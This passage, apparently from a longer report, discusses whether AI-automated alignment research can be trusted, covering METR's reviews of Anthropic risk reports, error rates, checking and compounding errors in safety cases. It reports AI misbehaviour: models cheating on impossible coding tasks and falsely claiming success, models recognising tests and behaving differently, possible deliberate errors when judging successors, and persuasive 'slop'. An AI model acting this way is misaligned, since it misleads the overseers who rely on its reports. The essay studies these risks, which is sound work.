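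This resembles the difference between judging an AI-written paper alone and judging it with its logs, although METR did not have the full logs. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they depended on Anthropic's choice of examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

People, not AI systems, are responsible for the claims in both Google's account and Anthropic's report, so neither case can be used to estimate how often AI-written safety claims are wrong. Both cases do show where errors in such claims can go unnoticed, whoever writes them.

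METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, including extensive non-public data from Anthropic. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. In both reviews METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion while doubting part of the case for it. The reasons for the conclusion matter because if a model is safe mainly due to its limited capabilities, that protection will weaken as its successors improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

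## Whether the record of other fields carries over to alignment research

AI laboratories plan to give AI systems a growing share of alignment research. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) discusses an early version of the plan. An OpenAI team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever hoped to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says this system could also work on alignment. But the company doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Anthropic says it might eventually want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

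Some people expect AI to take over most of this work soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that AI research and development will need no human involvement by the end of 2028 (cited in Lermen 2026). Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of aligning their successors and also make the strategic decisions. It suggests this would be safest with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

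Someone deciding how far to trust such work could try to learn from other fields by reasoning as follows:

1. AI-produced research in other fields contains subtle errors at a roughly known rate.
2. Similar AI systems produce alignment research in similar ways.
3. The checks that worked in other fields also exist for alignment.
4. Alignment research that passes similar checks therefore deserves similar trust.

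### What carries over from the error rates

The known error rates differ too much to summarize in a single figure. The newest models mistranslated about 1% of textbook statements into Lean, outside scientists rejected about 20% of Kosmos's statements, and half of the seemingly complete proofs in First Proof's June batch failed. These figures also count different things, so we can't use them to predict how many AI-written alignment papers will be wrong.

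The kinds of error found in other fields are a better guide to alignment research than the error rates. AI systems that write proofs often assert the hardest step without proving it, Kosmos was worse at interpreting data than at analysing them, and AI scientist systems often described methods that their code didn't use. Any of these errors could also occur in an alignment paper.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that errors may also be more common on harder tasks. They cite the AI companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but some alignment questions may be unanswerable with the available data.

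For the most part, similar systems work in similar ways in alignment research and in other fields. Claude and GPT models write proofs, analyse data and run alignment experiments. But a model's skill in one field may not extend to another. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Mathematical answers are often easy to score, so a model may be much better at mathematics than at judging what an experiment implies about future AI systems.

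Alignment research is also open to a mistake that has no counterpart in chemistry, because the language model being tested can read clues about the experiment. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI agent tests a model for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model sees the name, it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Rerunning the code would reproduce the misleading result.

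An AI system that assesses its own successor may also have an interest in the answer. It could make errors deliberately, and rates of accidental error cannot measure that risk.

### Questions without an agreed test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. They watch a score in "number go up" research, rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics in "normal science", and can only think and argue in "conceptual research".

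Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Researchers can score a method for reducing sycophancy, and they can run experiments to find out whether punishing a model for bad reasoning merely hides the behaviour. But a theory about the dangers of systems that don't exist yet is conceptual. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is also partly conceptual, because somebody has to judge what the evidence shows as a whole. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one in philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist. Most of the measured error rates for AI-produced research come from mathematics and experimental science, so they are a poor guide to conceptual work.

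Testing an alignment claim directly may also be too dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares this with training an AI system to make money. Developers could have it trade with virtual money, then trade with real money, and finally run a company. Each stage tests its ability more directly, and a failure mostly costs money. The most direct test of whether a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) is aligned would be to deploy it, and a failure could be catastrophic.

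Other fields have often corrected mistakes after people had relied on them. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. The experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake slowed physics but didn't endanger anyone. In alignment, a laboratory might rely on a mistaken result and release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

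Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training AI systems to win human approval makes the remaining errors harder to spot. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They miss 24 of the 100. If training then reduces each kind of error by the share that reviewers catch, 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones remain, and reviewers miss about 14 of these 24. They now miss fewer errors, but their miss rate has risen from 24% to 57%.

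In this example the research has improved, but if the model produces ten times as much, about 136 errors will get through instead of 24. Training might also teach the model to make weak work more persuasive, which would let even more errors through.

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, describes how such errors could lead to disaster. A laboratory asks an AI system of roughly human ability how to align a superintelligence. The system produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test the proposal on a superintelligence, so the laboratory wrongly concludes that the proposal works and builds the superintelligence. Asking the system to criticise its own proposal may not help, because finding an argument that convinces the researchers is easier than solving the problem.

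Wentworth considers this more likely than a disaster in which early systems deliberately deceive their developers, and therefore thinks research on controlling deceptive systems does little to reduce the overall risk. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of that research, replied that the essay described the research's main limitations reasonably well but didn't justify giving it less than, say, 20% of safety effort. They left open how likely deliberate deception is. Wentworth extrapolates the scenario from how laboratories behave now, and it depends on a laboratory acting on a solution it can't verify.

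### Experiments that are cheap to repeat

Much alignment research is ordinary machine learning, which is in some ways easier to check than chemistry or biology. Carlsmith points out that researchers can run experiments at computer speed and examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Replicating a cancer biology paper can take years, but a laboratory could quickly repeat training runs as short as those in Anthropic's August experiment.

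Tests on new tasks can show how widely a method works. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method from the company's April experiment recovered 94% of the performance gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding.

Jan Leike of Anthropic is more optimistic about alignment than before, partly because researchers can now measure progress on many of its problems. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved greatly on automated audits between May and November 2025. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. The model became both less aware of tests and better behaved, which is some evidence that the improvement was real.

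Researchers can safely get feedback on some alignment methods by testing them on current models. But Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. Griffin identifies a central disagreement over how far the lessons from these models apply to superhuman systems.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on the August experiment, addresses the worry about flawed human judgement. The researchers chose benchmarks in advance, so nobody had to make an open-ended judgement about whether a method worked. This requires a good benchmark, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have one. The company also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

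Leike suggests that models could replicate the most interesting results many times. A reader replied that closely related models might repeat the same errors of judgement, and that research involves too many judgements for people to check them all. Even writing the code for an experiment involves deciding what to plot and which patterns to mention. Replication would expose a lucky result but might miss a misinterpretation that all the models share.

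AI systems are also getting better at checking. Anthropic compared an automated system with people who had searched for weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. This would have been a real improvement, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

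### Whether checking is easier than producing

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. If this is right, people could safely use research they could not have produced themselves. Carlsmith adds that at first they would only need to recognise research that matches the work of the best human experts, not judge superhuman research.

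In mathematics, a result is easiest to check when a reader or computer can verify it directly, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture or a proof in Lean. Refereeing a prose proof is harder, but usually easier than discovering it.

But when people check a machine's work, checking can cost more than producing it. At First Proof, refereeing ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost far more than generating them. Anthropic similarly expects evaluation to replace a shortage of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. It also warns of an "alien science", in which people can no longer tell whether the models' ideas are sound.

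In materials science, making a sample was sometimes easier than identifying the crystals in it. For A-Lab's powders, identification could require specialist analysis and additional measurements.

Some alignment claims are easy to check. For example, another researcher can test whether a training method improves a score on new questions by running the method. A claim that no situation will make a model cause serious harm is harder to check, because there are too many situations to test. A reviewer can confirm a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim. Computer security has the same problem, because confirming a known flaw is much easier than showing that a program has none.

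Experiments could show how well people check conceptual work. Carlsmith suggests planting mistakes in philosophical arguments and measuring whether people who miss them at first can find them with AI help. In another test, physicists who don't know string theory would try to reproduce recent results in that field with help from an AI system that has never seen those results. These tests would give miss rates for problems with known answers, though open questions about future AI systems might be harder.

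### The same error rate in a catalogue and a safety case

Even if checks in materials science and alignment worked equally well, so that 5% of accepted results were wrong in each field, that wouldn't justify relying on the results in the same way.

A catalogue of 1,000 new materials would have about 50 wrong entries. Each would cost a chemist one failed synthesis, and the other 950 would still be useful. Now consider a safety case with ten steps, all of which must hold. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is:

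0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

There is therefore a 40% chance that at least one step is wrong. The chance that the system is dangerous could be much lower, since a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed. But the argument would be a poor basis for releasing the system. To make the whole argument 95% reliable, the error rate for each step would have to fall to about 0.5%.

The 60% figure depends on the errors being independent. If all ten steps relied on one assumption and could fail only together, the chance that the whole case held would be 95%. If no two errors ever occurred together, it would be 50%.

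Shared errors do more harm when several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. Suppose any one paper would be enough if it were sound, and each has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were unsound would be about one in ten trillion. If the papers could fail only because they all relied on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single paper.

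Errors could also accumulate as each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Pachocki wants increasingly automated research to help build safety cases for more capable systems step by step. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row were right would again be 60%. People might catch a mistake before it affected the next generation, but later systems could also be harder to assess. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can already rely less on one of its main methods, monitoring a model's written reasoning.
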